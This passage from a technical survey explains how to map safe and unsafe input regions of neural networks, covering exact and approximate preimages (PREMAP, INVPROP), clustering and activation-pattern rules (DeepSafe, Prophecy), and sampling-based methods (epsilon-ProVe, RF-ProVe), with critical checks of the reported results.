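If the program splits on every unstable node, all its bounds become exact, and Zhang and colleagues prove that it then finds the true preimage. The problem is that n nodes can divide the input space into as many as 2ⁿ pieces, one for each combination of active and inactive nodes, with the network linear on each piece. A first layer of 100 nodes can divide the space of 784-pixel pictures into as many as 2¹⁰⁰ pieces, or about 10³⁰.

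Complexity theory gives strong reasons to think that no cleverer method avoids this growth. Guy Katz and colleagues, who built Reluplex, proved that deciding whether any input violates a property is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. Here the solution is a violating input, and checking it means running the network once. Nobody knows of a fast method for any NP-complete problem, and finding one would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

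A map requires more than this decision, because it must account for all the violating inputs. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) prove in *The #DNN-Verification Problem* that counting these inputs is #P-complete. The count is finite because computers store numbers with finite precision. The class #P, pronounced "sharp P", consists of the counting versions of NP problems, which ask how many solutions exist instead of whether one exists. A problem is #P-complete if it belongs to this class and a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every other problem in the class. Counting is at least as hard as deciding, since the count shows whether any solution exists, and it can be much harder. For example, a computer can quickly decide whether 100 workers can fill 100 jobs, each taking one they are qualified for, but counting the possible assignments is #P-complete.

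These results concern the worst case. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, cites a proof by Soltanalian that exact verification still takes more than polynomial time on average when small random noise is added to every weight, unless a widely held assumption of complexity theory is false. This largely rules out the possibility that only contrived networks with finely tuned weights are hard to verify.

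Wurm also considers networks whose weights are uncertain, for instance because radiation may flip bits in a flight computer's memory. Deciding whether some set of weights within small ranges causes a violation is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This is at least as hard as any problem in NP and probably harder. The problem is just as hard for networks without ReLUs, which are easy to verify when the weights are fixed. A proof that a region is safe therefore applies only to one exact set of weights, and extending it to cover faulty memory is harder than the original proof.

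Approximation avoids computing the exact border, but it isn't guaranteed to be fast. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* that no theorem gives the number of pieces a sound approximation needs for a given coverage. The program has to keep splitting and estimate its coverage as it goes. They therefore accept a small share of wrong points within each region and work from random samples, using methods that a later section covers.

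### From exact preimages to PREMAP

In 2020, Kyle Matoba and François Fleuret computed exact preimages for VCAS, a set of nine small networks that advise pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision. Each network has four inputs and 21 hidden nodes. When Zhang and colleagues reran the exact method on these networks, it produced an average of 131 polytopes per network and took about an hour and 45 minutes.

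*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) introduced INVPROP, short for inverse bound propagation, which computes over-approximations instead of exact preimages. INVPROP uses the condition on the output to narrow the range of each node, whereas ordinary bounding finds the range over the whole box, including inputs that don't produce the outputs of interest. In the two-input example, an unsafe output requires ReLU(z) + x₂ < 0.5. Neither term can be negative, so x₂ and z must both be below 0.5, and z must be above −0.5. This halves the range of z, so the straight lines that bound the ReLU fit more closely, and the program can repeat the step to narrow the ranges further. The amount of computation grows with the square of the number of layers, because the program must propagate each layer's new bounds back to the input.

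PREMAP, which Zhang and colleagues published in July 2025, produces both inner and outer approximations and puts more effort into choosing where to cut. For an inner approximation it works as follows:

1. Bound the network over the whole box and read off a polytope.
2. Draw random points in each piece and estimate how much of the preimage the polytope there misses. Choose the piece with the largest gap.
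3. Cut that piece. For an input cut, try every input and keep the cut that promises the largest polytopes. For a node split, choose the unstable node that divides the random points most evenly.
4. Bound both halves again, and adjust the slopes α so that the polytopes cover as much volume as possible.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the polytopes reach a target coverage or the program reaches its limit.

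In the fourth step, PREMAP adjusts the slopes to enlarge the polytope, even if this makes the lower bound worse at its lowest point. A verifier instead adjusts them to raise that lowest point, because a single bad input makes the region unsafe. After a node split, PREMAP can also adjust a coefficient β. On the side where z ≥ 0, subtracting βz from a lower bound leaves it valid for any β ≥ 0, and a well-chosen β can enlarge the polytope considerably.

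A user can stop the program at any time and keep a valid, if smaller, safe region. The random points only guide the search, and proved bounds guarantee that every polytope is safe. The coverage figure, however, is an estimate, since nobody can compute the true volume of the preimage. Björklund and colleagues later added confidence intervals to it. With 2,000 points, the intervals were less than one percentage point wide for most tasks.

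Zhang and colleagues illustrate the method with a square car park, two units on each side, divided into four equal lots. A network with 20 hidden nodes receives a position and predicts which lot it is in. For the first lot, where both coordinates lie between 0 and 1, one of the initial cuts is x₂ ≤ 0.33x₁ + 0.63. This cut excludes (0, 0.8), which is in the lot, so the program has to keep splitting. The final four polytopes cover 95.7% of the region that the network assigns to this lot, and the outer approximation is 9.2% larger than that region. The undecided strip along the border therefore has about 13.5% of the region's area.

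| Method, average over four lots | Time, inner | Coverage, inner | Time, outer | Size, outer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact preimage | 3,175 s | 100% | 3,175 s | 100% |
| INVPROP | 2.4 s | 90.9% | 0.8 s | 105.9% |
| PREMAP | 1.1 s | 94.5% | 1.1 s | 108.1% |

PREMAP needed three or four polytopes per lot, against an average of 13 for the exact method. PREMAP stopped once it had passed 90% coverage from inside or 110% from outside, so the percentages reflect that stopping rule rather than the best it could do. INVPROP was faster and tighter from outside on this small network, but PREMAP did clearly better on larger controllers. For a simulated moon lander, INVPROP took 325 seconds to reach 76% coverage from inside, and PREMAP took 8 seconds.

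The number of pieces rises quickly with the size of the network and the region. For the formation-flying controller, which has two layers of 256 nodes, PREMAP needed 211 polytopes and three minutes to cover 75% of the preimage in a narrow range of positions. When Zhang and colleagues tripled the width of that range, PREMAP needed 677 polytopes and almost ten minutes.

The polytopes can also be used to show that a network gives the right output in at least a certain proportion of a region. In one VCAS scenario, the other aircraft is lower and descending while the aircraft being advised is climbing, so the right advice is "clear of conflict". Zhang and colleagues showed in 5.6 seconds that the network gives this advice in at least 90% of the scenario's volume.

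### What happens with images

The largest image task in Zhang and colleagues' paper uses a handwritten-digit classifier with 784 input pixels and six layers of 100 nodes. The box C surrounds one image, and the program searches for the preimage, the part of the box in which the label stays correct. When every pixel could change by up to 6% of the brightness range, two polytopes appeared to cover the whole box after three seconds. At 7% the program needed 40 polytopes to cover 75% of the preimage, and at 9% it needed 563 and took six minutes. These small percentage increases make the box much larger, with its volume growing by a factor of about 10⁵² between 6% and 7%.

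Zhang and colleagues also let a few pixels take any value while the rest of the picture stayed fixed. The program handled a central patch of 3 by 3 pixels easily, but with 4 by 4 pixels it had covered only 43% after 678 polytopes and more than eight minutes. Patches could be larger in a corner, where the digit classifier depends less on the pixels.

For changes of up to 4% in every pixel, α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, returned "unknown", while PREMAP covered 100% of the box with polytopes in three seconds. Zhang and colleagues note that this coverage figure is subject to sampling error, and in 784 dimensions sampling can miss a great deal. Suppose the polytopes leave out every picture whose pixels lie, on average, in the lowest 40% of their permitted ranges. Those pictures make up less than one part in 10²⁰ of the volume, so no practical sample would include one. The estimated coverage would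 be 100%, yet a violating input could be among them. PREMAP proves the polytopes safe, but it doesn't establish whether the whole box is safe, which is what the verifier tried to determine.

PREMAP2, by Björklund and colleagues, extends PREMAP to colour images of 32 by 32 pixels and to convolutional networks, the usual design for images. Their example network has three convolutional layers, the first with 28,800 nodes. The main change is that PREMAP2 gives priority to splitting nodes whose straight-line bounds are loose and strongly affect the output, whereas PREMAP only balances the two halves. PREMAP2 also draws new random points when a piece has too few left, and takes shortcuts where all the points fall on one side of a split.

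They report that three times as many non-trivial patch cases now finish within ten minutes. Their detailed results for traffic signs, with patches of 3 by 3 to 6 by 6 pixels, show a slightly smaller gain for inner approximations, which prove a label correct. Among the cases that needed splitting, the share that reached 90% coverage rose from 32% to 79% on a fully connected network and from 30% to 68% on the convolutional one, so between two and two and a half times as many cases reached it. The gain for outer approximations was much larger, from 4% to 61% on the fully connected network and from 0% to 50% on the convolutional one.

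The comparison on control tasks is less clear, because Björklund and colleagues made both programs split on nodes. With this restriction, PREMAP2 covered 47% of the formation-flying preimage in ten minutes and PREMAP covered none of it. But PREMAP had already covered 75% in three minutes over the same range of positions when it split on inputs. PREMAP2 is therefore an improvement for images, but it doesn't replace splitting on inputs when there are few of them.

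A user can also weight each input by how likely it is to occur in operation, so that coverage measures probability rather than volume. In a dark photograph, for example, the user can give less weight to patches with very bright pixels, which the same camera would rarely record. The estimate becomes unreliable if nearly all the weight falls on a small part of the box, because few random points land there.

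Exact preimages are currently practical for networks with about 20 hidden nodes and a handful of inputs. Inner and outer approximations work for controllers with up to about eight inputs and several hundred nodes. They also work for small convolutional networks on images of 32 by 32 pixels, but only for a region around one image, in which either every pixel changes slightly or at most 36 of the 1,024 pixels change freely. A runway detector that takes full camera frames is far beyond these methods, and so is a region such as "all approaches in clear air", unless a decoder reduces the region to a few scene parameters. Björklund and colleagues leave larger convolutional networks and transformers to future work.

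### Grading violations by severity

All these methods classify outputs only as acceptable or unacceptable, so they treat a network that mistakes a stop sign for a yield sign the same as one that mistakes it for a 50 mph speed limit sign. *Advancing Neural Network Verification Through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli, 2025) proposes that engineers arrange the outputs in a hierarchy and that the verifier report which level holds.

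Suppose the picture shows a stop sign, and the verifier finds that the "stop" score lies between 1 and 3 and the "yield" score between 2 and 4. The ranges overlap, so the verifier can't determine which label scores highest. An ordinary verifier would split the region further or return "unknown". But if the engineers have placed both labels in a group of safety-critical signs, and every label outside the group scores below 2, the highest-scoring label must be in the group. The verifier then returns "abstract safe", meaning that the network may confuse signs within the group but never gives the sign a label outside it.

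This could save work, because the program can stop splitting as soon as it settles the level that matters, though the problem remains NP-hard in the worst case. The grades also suit a map of the input space. Each level accepts all the outputs of the stricter level and some more, so the safe regions nest, with an inner region where the label is exactly right and a wider one where the error is tolerable. Marzari and colleagues used the idea on a simulated robot that works alongside people, ranking attacks by how many levels they broke. They also applied it to standard image benchmarks, where some networks that counted as "not robust" made only tolerable mistakes.

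The engineers decide which mistakes are tolerable. The stop-and-yield group treats two mistakes alike, even though stopping at a yield sign loses only a few seconds while merely slowing down at a stop sign may cause a crash. Marzari and colleagues suggest that the vehicle could slow down and stop for any sign in the group. "Abstract safe" describes how the car will behave only if the car follows such a rule.

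## Growing regions from labelled examples and neuron activations

The preimage methods start from a region in which every input has the same correct output. For images, labelled data can suggest such regions. An engineer groups examples that share a label, guesses that all inputs near the group have that label too, and uses a verifier to check whether the network outputs that label throughout the region. The verifier checks only the network's outputs, so the guess about the correct label still rests on the data.

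### Clusters as candidate regions

In *DeepSafe* (2017), Gopinath, Katz and colleagues make the guess with k-means, a standard algorithm that sorts points into k clusters. It starts with k random centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until no point changes cluster. K-means normally ignores labels, but DeepSafe uses them to decide when to stop splitting:

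1. Set k to the number of different labels and cluster all the labelled inputs.
2. If a cluster contains several labels, run k-means again inside it, with k set to the number of labels there. Continue until each cluster has a single label, l.
3. Compute each cluster's centre c and its radius r, the average distance from the centre to the cluster's inputs.
4. Rank the clusters by density, which is the number of inputs divided by r, and keep the densest.
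5. For each wrong label, ask a verifier whether that label can score as high as l anywhere within r of the centre.

A ball that reached the farthest input would contain the whole cluster, but examples are sparse near the edge and the right label may change there. Using the average distance as the radius is more cautious but covers less. In five dimensions, a ball with 80% of the full radius has about a third of the volume.

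For a wrong label l′, the verifier searches for an input x that satisfies

‖x − c‖ ≤ r and score(x, l′) ≥ score(x, l).

If no such input exists, the region is safe against l′, which Gopinath and colleagues call targeted robustness. If this holds for every wrong label, l wins everywhere in the ball and the region is safe in the full sense. If the verifier does find an input, l′ scores at least as high as l there, but a third label may score higher than both. (In ACAS Xu the lowest score wins, so the comparison of scores runs the other way.)

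Proving safety against a single label can be useful on its own. Gopinath and colleagues give the example of a proof that a network never classifies a green traffic light as red, which is useful even if the network sometimes classifies green as yellow. Checking one label at a time also means that a timeout on one label doesn't affect the results for the others. Gopinath and colleagues start with the wrong label that scores highest at the centre, because that label is the most likely to have a counterexample, and verifiers usually find counterexamples faster than they prove that none exist.

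### Results on aircraft encounters and on digits

Gopinath and colleagues first tried the method on one of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. They had 2,662,704 inputs with known labels, which formed 7,100 clusters of several inputs and 146 of just one. They ran the verifier, Reluplex, for up to 12 hours on each of the 40 densest clusters.

| Result | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Safe against every wrong advisory | 18 |
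| Safe against some, timeout on the rest | 9 |
| Timeout on every wrong advisory | 3 |
| Counterexample found | 6 |

These add up to 36 of the 40 clusters, and Gopinath and colleagues do not account for the other four. The sample is also small and favourable, since the 40 clusters are about 0.6% of the total and were chosen for their density.

The developers of ACAS Xu advised that a counterexample was likely to be a real error only if the other aircraft's heading and the two speeds matched those of nearby inputs that the network handled correctly. Gopinath and colleagues therefore repeated the search in the six clusters that had counterexamples, with these three values fixed once at the cluster's centre and once at their most common combination. Two clusters then had no counterexamples. The other four still had some, including cases where the network advised a strong left turn instead of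 a strong right. The developers accepted these as valid errors but considered them border cases of little importance.

Gopinath and colleagues describe the network as having 8 hidden layers with 300 nodes each, or 2,400 in total. This is almost certainly a mistake, because Katz and colleagues, who built Reluplex, give 6 hidden layers with 300 nodes in total. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the method can handle a network with 2,400 nodes.

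The other correction concerns distance. Gopinath and colleagues clustered the encounters by straight-line (L2) distance. Reluplex can't handle that formula, so for the proofs they kept the same r but switched to L1 distance, which adds up the differences in each coordinate. They justify the switch by stating that the L1 distance never exceeds the L2 distance, but the reverse is true. A point that lies 3 away in one coordinate and 4 in another is at an L2 distance of 5 and an L1 distance of 7. Their conclusion still holds, because every point within r by L1 is also within r by L2, so the L1 ball lies inside the L2 ball. But in five dimensions it fills only about 5% of the L2 ball's volume, so most of the space in even the 18 "safe" clusters is unchecked.

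*LEVIS (2024)* looks for the largest region a verifier can confirm, using a union of balls. Larger balls cover more of the input space, but they rely more heavily on the assumption that the correct label stays the same throughout each ball.

The second experiment used 60,000 handwritten digits and L1 distance throughout. Gopinath and colleagues tested the ten densest clusters against nine wrong labels each. The verifier found counterexamples in 88 of the 90 cases. The exceptions were the lowest-scoring wrong label in each of the two densest clusters. Gopinath and colleagues turned the counterexamples into pictures and checked by eye that they were real errors.

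Some of this contrast is due to the network, since digit classifiers of this kind are known to be easy to fool. But the digits had also clustered less well, before the network was used. Leaving aside clusters of a single input, the encounters formed clusters of about 375 inputs on average, while the digits formed 4,524 clusters of about 13 pictures. Another 3,029 digit clusters held one picture each, so k-means often had to keep splitting until only one picture was left. One reason is that five dimensions take far fewer examples to fill than 784. Another is that pixel distance is a poor guide to what a picture shows. If the pictures in a cluster differ from its centre by 5% of the brightness range per pixel on average, r is 784 × 0.05, or about 39. A change of that size can turn 39 pixels from black to white, which is enough to draw a new stroke, but it can also come from a slightly different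 slant that leaves the digit the same.

In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) compared all pairs of pictures of the same digit by the largest change in any one pixel. For every digit, even the closest pair differed by clearly more than 5% of the brightness range, the largest change used in the 2021 verification contest. A test picture can also lie farther from its nearest training picture than an adversarial example does. They report that neighbourhoods around the training pictures cover 0% of the test pictures, so proofs about those neighbourhoods would not apply to any new digit.

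### Rules over which nodes are on

Another method groups inputs by how the network processes them. A ReLU node is on if its output is positive and off if its output is zero. Inputs with the same label tend to switch on many of the same nodes. In *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Gopinath, Converse and colleagues look for rules of the form "if these nodes are on and those are off, the network outputs this label". The method later became a tool called Prophecy.

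Their example is a network with two inputs whose first layer has the nodes A = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and B = ReLU(x₁ + x₂). When A is on and B is off, the remaining layers give class 1 a score of 0.5A and class 2 a score of −0.5A, so class 1 wins. The rule is therefore "A on and B off implies class 1". As an input region it reads

x₁ − x₂ > 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0,

which is a right-angled wedge with its tip at the origin. The network outputs class 1 at every point in the wedge, but at some points outside it as well. When both nodes are on, the input (1, 0) gives class 1 and (4, 3) gives class 2. In any circle around the origin, the wedge makes up about 57% of the area that the network assigns to class 1.

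For larger networks, Prophecy learns the rules from data. It runs the network on many examples and records which nodes in a chosen layer are on. It then trains a decision tree, a model that predicts the output by checking one node at a time. If all the examples at the end of a path have the same output, the path is a candidate rule, and the rule's support is the number of examples that follow the path. A verifier then tries to prove that the rule holds for every input.

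A rule that fixes all the nodes up to a given layer describes one of the polytopes on which those layers are linear. These polytopes tend to be tiny. In a digit classifier with ten layers of ten nodes, a rule that fixed all 100 nodes held for just one training picture. A rule over a single later layer leaves the earlier nodes free, so its region combines many polytopes. Five such rules in the same classifier each held for between 3,075 and 5,333 pictures. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications (2024)* points out that leaving more nodes free enlarges the region, which may then be non-convex, a shape that no box or ball can match.

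On an ACAS Xu network, one rule for "clear of conflict" had a support of 109,417 out of 384,221 inputs. Reluplex could prove the rule only after Gopinath and colleagues strengthened it by fixing more nodes. For one application, they fixed 48 of the 50 nodes in the layer. They do not give the strengthened rule's support, so the proved region may contain fewer than 109,417 of the inputs.

They also split part of the original region into polytopes and proved 3,600 of them, taking about a minute each. These polytopes contained only 5,532 of the examples, or about one and a half each. To make the polytopes readable, Gopinath and colleagues fitted a box inside each one. One box covers distances from 37,087 to 60,760 and own speeds from 837 to 1,200, but allows only one heading for the other aircraft. Of the 20 proved boxes that they list, 18 fix at least one coordinate at a single value, so they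 have no volume.

The rules worked better as intermediate steps in other proofs. Reluplex had not settled one ACAS Xu property within 12 hours. When Gopinath and colleagues split the problem into the regions described by the rules and ran the parts in parallel, no part took longer than 2 hours and 10 minutes. The method can also outline unsafe regions. They took a picture of a 1 that the digit classifier had classified as a 2, extracted its rule, and obtained a box in the input space containing more pictures that the network also misclassifies as 2s.

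### Results on vision networks

In *Prophecy* (2025), Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman present the finished tool. It also allows rules with thresholds, such as "this node's value is above 0.7". They applied it to a convolutional digit classifier and to CLIP, a large model that matches pictures with captions. In the table, precision is the share of test pictures following a rule that have the outcome the rule predicts. Recall is the share of test pictures with that outcome that follow the rule.

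| Predicted outcome | Support | Precision | Recall | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 2, correctly recognised | 917 | 94.7% | 18.4% | Against six of nine wrong labels |
| Digit 5, correctly recognised | 4,332 | 100% | 78.2% | Complete |
| Digit misread | 54 | 80% | 30% | None reported |
| CLIP correct | 277 | 67.0% | 69.0% | None reported |
| CLIP wrong | 21 | 36.4% | 8.2% | None reported |

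The rule for the digit 5 comes close to restating that 5 has the highest score, so proving it adds little, although it looks like the best result and the verifier proved it in 15 seconds. The rule applies to a layer of ten nodes that appears to be the output layer, with one score for each digit. It requires the score for 5 to be above 2,202.6 and puts an upper limit on every other score. All these limits are below 1,779 except the one for 9. Gopinath and colleagues had themselves warned in their 2019 paper that rules too close to the output are uninteresting.

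The rule for the digit 2 applies to an earlier layer of 32 nodes. The verifier ruled out the labels 4 to 9 and timed out on 0, 1 and 3, so the region is proven safe only against certain labels, as in DeepSafe. The whole attempt took 20 minutes. In both proofs, Prophecy restricts the search to pictures whose pixels and activations stay within the ranges found among the training pictures that follow the rule, so a new picture can follow the rule and still fall outside the proof.

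For CLIP, Gopinath and colleagues used 400 pictures of cars and trucks that the model had classified correctly and 97 that it had misclassified. The resulting rules seem to do little better than chance on the test set, although the researchers think they show potential. The reported percentages imply a test set of 100 correct and 49 wrong cases, so 67% of the cases were correct. The rule for correct cases has a precision of 67.0%, which is no better than calling every case correct. The rule for errors is right in 4 of 11 cases (36%), against 33% by chance. Both rules were perfect on the training pictures. With 263,168 activations per picture and only a few hundred pictures, a decision tree can easily find a node that separates the two groups by coincidence.

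### One pattern for a whole class

Geng and colleagues build a single pattern for each digit, without needing a decision tree. The pattern includes each node that is in the same state, on or off, for at least a fraction δ of that digit's training pictures. Lowering δ adds nodes to the pattern, which makes the region smaller. Their counts for the 10,000 test pictures, summed over the ten digits, are as follows.

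| δ | Pictures that follow their own digit's pattern | Matches with another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 778 | 0 |

For δ = 0.99, a verifier proved that the network outputs "1" for every input that follows the pattern for the digit 1, with no limit on distance. This region contains 959 of the 1,135 test pictures of a 1 (84%), while the neighbourhoods contain none. Geng and colleagues report such a proof only for the digit 1. They also proved that, for δ = 0.99, no input can follow the patterns of two different digits.

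Small colour photographs are harder. No pattern held for all the training pictures of a class, and Geng and colleagues tested patterns only in combination with a neighbourhood around one picture. They chose seven pictures with a known adversarial example nearby. With δ = 0.9 and changes of up to 12% of the brightness range, the verifier proved three of the seven safe against one wrong label. The adversarial examples still exist, but they don't follow the pattern, so they fall outside the region. The proof is therefore useful only if the system checks the pattern of each live input (a later section covers such monitors).

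Activation patterns can also save computation. If a node is on for one picture and off for another, the node is unstable in any region that contains both, which adds to the verifier's computation. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks (2025)* therefore groups pictures by the number of nodes in which their patterns differ, and verifies the neighbourhoods of similar pictures together.

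### Do nearby inputs have the same true label?

DeepSafe depends on the hypothesis that every input within r of a cluster's centre has the true label l. The verifier has no access to true labels, so a successful proof does not imply this hypothesis, although Gopinath and colleagues write that it does.

When the hypothesis fails and the network's output differs from l, the verifier returns a counterexample, which an expert can examine to decide which label is right. This happened with the ACAS Xu clusters. If the network outputs l where the true label is something else, the verifier returns no counterexample. Gopinath and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and link it to unrepresentative training data.

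Suppose one cluster for the runway detector consists of foggy pictures labelled "no runway". A picture with a faint runway in the fog differs from them in only a few pixels, so it can lie well inside the ball. If the detector outputs "no runway" for the whole ball, the verifier will prove the region safe even though the detector misses the faint runway.

An engineer could find such cases by counting how many labelled examples left out of the clustering fall inside a ball but have a different label from it. DeepSafe leaves no examples for this check because it clusters all the labelled inputs, including the test set. The counts by Geng and colleagues provide such a check for activation patterns, at least on pictures from the same collection as the training data. At δ = 0.99, 24 of the 7,839 matches, or 0.3%, were with the wrong digit. Some mismatches may reflect doubtful labels, because Geng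 and colleagues found pictures with different labels that look alike even to people, including a 7 that could pass for a 1.

Activation patterns can reproduce the network's mistakes because they come from the network itself. Clusters in pixel space depend only on the data, so they can reveal where the network disagrees with it. If the runway detector never learned to distinguish a taxiway from a runway, pictures of both will switch on the same nodes and follow the same rule, and a verifier may well prove that the rule implies "runway". Someone would find the mistake only by running labelled pictures of taxiways through the detector.

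## Estimating regions by random sampling

The methods so far rely on a verifier, which has to analyze the network's nodes and so works only on small networks or small regions. Random sampling requires only running the network and checking its outputs, so it also works on networks with millions of nodes. However, a region estimated to be safe may contain inputs on which the property fails, and the method only limits the share of the region's volume they occupy, with a stated confidence.

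### What a clean sample shows

Suppose an engineer draws n points uniformly and independently from a region and checks whether the property holds at each one. If the region's purity is p, each point passes with probability p, and all n pass with probability pⁿ. An engineer who accepts a region only when all n points pass therefore has less than an Rⁿ chance of accepting a region with purity below R. When all n points pass, statisticians say that purity is at least R with confidence 1 − Rⁿ.

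To reach a confidence of 1 − δ, the engineer needs

n = ln δ / ln R

points, rounded up. For a purity of 99.5% and a confidence of 99.9%, n is 1,379. The number of inputs, the size of the network and the shape of the region do not appear in the formula. Higher confidence is cheap, since cutting δ by a factor of ten takes only about 460 more points. Higher purity is expensive, because cutting the impure share by a factor of ten takes ten times as many points. Limiting it to one part in a billion would take about 7 billion.

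A map contains many regions, and any of them could be wrong. For 99.9% confidence that 10,000 regions all meet the limit, (1 − Rⁿ)^10,000 must be at least 0.999. This takes about 3,216 points per region, a little more than twice as many as for a single region.

A confidence of 99.9% means that the test accepts a region that isn't pure enough at most 0.1% of the time. It doesn't mean that an accepted region has a 99.9% chance of being pure enough. If someone tests 100,000 regions that all fall just short of the limit, about 100 will pass, even though none of them is pure enough. The number of regions tested therefore matters as well as the number accepted.

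The bound comes from the statistician Samuel Wilks, who published a more general version in 1942. With confidence 1 − Rⁿ, at least a share R of the region has outputs no lower than the lowest output in a sample of n. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, point out that this does not limit how far below that value the remaining outputs may fall. They limit that distance using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest and smallest values in a sample. They then estimate each hidden node's range from samples and use these ranges to tighten the straight-line bounds that verifiers compute. The tighter bounds gave answers, with at least 99% confidence, to some competition problems that ordinary verifiers had left unsolved.

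Accepting a region only when its sample contains no failures can also reject good regions. To show with 99.9% confidence that the runway detector misses at most 1% of the time, an engineer needs 688 approaches without a miss. In clear air the detector misses only 0.1% of the time, yet it would pass this test only about half the time. The engineer can instead plan to fly 920 approaches and allow one miss, which gives the same confidence and raises the chance of passing to about 77%.

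### Sampling a box and splitting it

ε-ProVe, by Marzari and colleagues, uses this bound to build a map. It uses the splitting procedure from the first section, but runs the network on 3,500 random points in each box instead of computing guaranteed bounds. It labels the box safe if every point passes and unsafe if every point fails, and otherwise splits it, down to a minimum size.

Sampling can make a box look safe when a small part of it fails. This error is more dangerous than the effect of a verifier's loose bounds, which can only leave a box undecided.

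The table compares a reference value with the safe volume that ε-ProVe found. For the first network, the reference is an exact count. For the other two, it is the share of a million random points that passed, which shows how much of the domain is safe but not where.

| Network | Inputs | Safe boxes | Safe volume found | Time | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small test network | 2 | 335 | 78.50% | 0.4 s | 79.1% (exact, 234 min) |
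| Robot navigation | 22 | 545 | 64.72% | 60.6 s | 67.59% (sampled) |
| ACAS Xu, one property | 5 | 2,462 | 97.47% | 26.9 s | 99.25% (sampled) |

The safe boxes in the ACAS Xu map leave out 2.53% of the domain, but the network fails on only about 0.75%. An engineer who switches the network off everywhere outside those boxes would therefore disable it over more than three times the volume where it fails.

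The boxes were purer than the bound requires. On another two-input network, Marzari and colleagues ran an exact counter on all 252 boxes that ε-ProVe had labelled safe. Only two contained violations, which filled 0.031% and 0.049% of their volume. The paper compares these figures with a limit of 0.05%, but a purity of 99.5% allows 0.5%. On a different ACAS Xu network, ε-ProVe labelled the whole domain safe after one sample, and a verifier confirmed that it contains no violations. The sample alone supported only a purity of 99.8%.

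The number of boxes depends heavily on where the program cuts. The fastest rule is to choose the cut that best separates passing points from failing ones in the sample. When the program instead picked an input at random and cut at the median of the passing points, the same ACAS Xu property took 22,853 boxes and more than four minutes.

### Testing the coverage guarantee

Marzari and colleagues also prove a lower limit on coverage. Let ε be the side of the smallest box the program considers, with every input scaled to run from 0 to 1, and imagine a grid with that spacing. Suppose that the truly safe set can be cut into boxes whose sides are all at least kε long. A safe box may end partway through a grid cell on each side, so along each dimension it can lose up to two cells out of k. In d dimensions, the program is therefore guaranteed to find at least

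((k − 2)/k)^d

of the safe set.

With k = 10, the guaranteed coverage is 64% in two dimensions, 33% in five and 0.7% in 22. Measured coverage was much higher, at about 98% for ACAS Xu and 96% for the 22-input robot. To guarantee 64% in 22 dimensions, k would have to be about 100.

The guarantee also assumes that the safe set consists of boxes. A ReLU network's safe set usually has slanted borders, so a finite number of boxes can't fill it exactly, just as a finite number of rectangles can't fill a triangle. For such a network, the formula applies only to the part of the safe set that sufficiently large boxes can fill.

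The theorem also requires R > 1 − ε^d, where ε^d is the volume of the smallest box. When every sampled point in a box fails, the program labels the box unsafe, but up to 0.5% of it may still be safe. If the smallest box is smaller than that, the program can discard a whole safe box inside an unsafe one. The condition prevents this by keeping 1 − R below the volume of the smallest box.

The experiments do not meet this condition. They allow up to 18 splits in a row, so if each split halves the box, the smallest box has 1/2¹⁸ of the domain's volume, or about 0.0004%. The allowed impure share is 0.5%, about 1,300 times larger. Meeting the condition would take at least 1.8 million points per box instead of 3,500. The cutting rule in the experiments can also produce boxes smaller than repeated halving would, which would require even more points.

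For the robot, the guarantee would be vacuous even if the condition held. Eighteen halvings across 22 inputs leave boxes with an average side of about 0.57, so a safe box with sides three times as long would not fit in the domain. The evidence for ε-ProVe's coverage therefore comes from the comparisons in the table. The purity bound follows from the clean samples alone, so it does not depend on this condition.

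### Fewer and larger boxes

ε-ProVe makes one sequence of cuts, and an early cut through the middle of a large safe region divides that region for good. RF-ProVe, a later method by Marzari and colleagues, builds many decision trees so that a region cut in one tree may stay whole in another. The method has five steps:

1. Draw 20,000 random points from the domain and record whether the property holds at each.
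2. Train many trees, each on a different random selection of these points and each at most five cuts deep. Every path through a tree ends in a box.
3. Keep the boxes in which all the training points pass.
4. Draw fresh random points in each of these boxes and discard the box if any point fails.
5. Remove duplicate boxes, and stop once the collection reaches the target coverage.

The fresh points are necessary because a tree places its cuts to separate passing points from failing ones. A box may therefore contain no failing training points only because of where the tree happened to cut. For a simulated moon lander, omitting the fourth step raised the impure share of the volume labelled safe from 0.3% to 3.5%, and the number of boxes in the map from 42 to 190. The step made little difference on an easier task, balancing a pole on a cart.

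The next table compares RF-ProVe with ε-ProVe and PREMAP by number of regions, coverage and time. PREMAP's regions are proven safe, while those from the other two methods had measured impurities of at most 0.5%.

| Controller | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | 15; 90.8%; 12.8 s | 122; 90.5%; 0.65 s | 15; 90.5%; 0.3 s |
| Cart and pole | 66; 75.5%; 32 s | 72; 76.5%; 2 s | 22; 76.8%; 4.5 s |
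| Moon lander | 97; 75.1%; 85 s | 440; 76.5%; 12 s | 42; 75.6%; 59 s |
| Formation flying | 1,002; 78.7%; 656 s | 4,929; 85.0%; 260 s | 136; 90.1%; 66 s |

RF-ProVe's advantage is largest on the formation-flying controller, where it was the only method to reach the 90% target and ε-ProVe ran into memory problems. On the two middle tasks, ε-ProVe was faster but produced more boxes. Comparing box counts somewhat favours RF-ProVe, because its boxes may overlap.

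Overlap also weakens the guarantee for the map as a whole. Suppose two boxes each have a volume of 1, of which 0.005 is impure, and they share a pure region of volume 0.9. Their union has a volume of 1.1, of which 0.01 is impure. That is about 0.9%, although each box meets the 0.5% limit on its own. The paper's proof treats the sum of the box volumes as the volume of their union, which is correct only when the boxes don't overlap.

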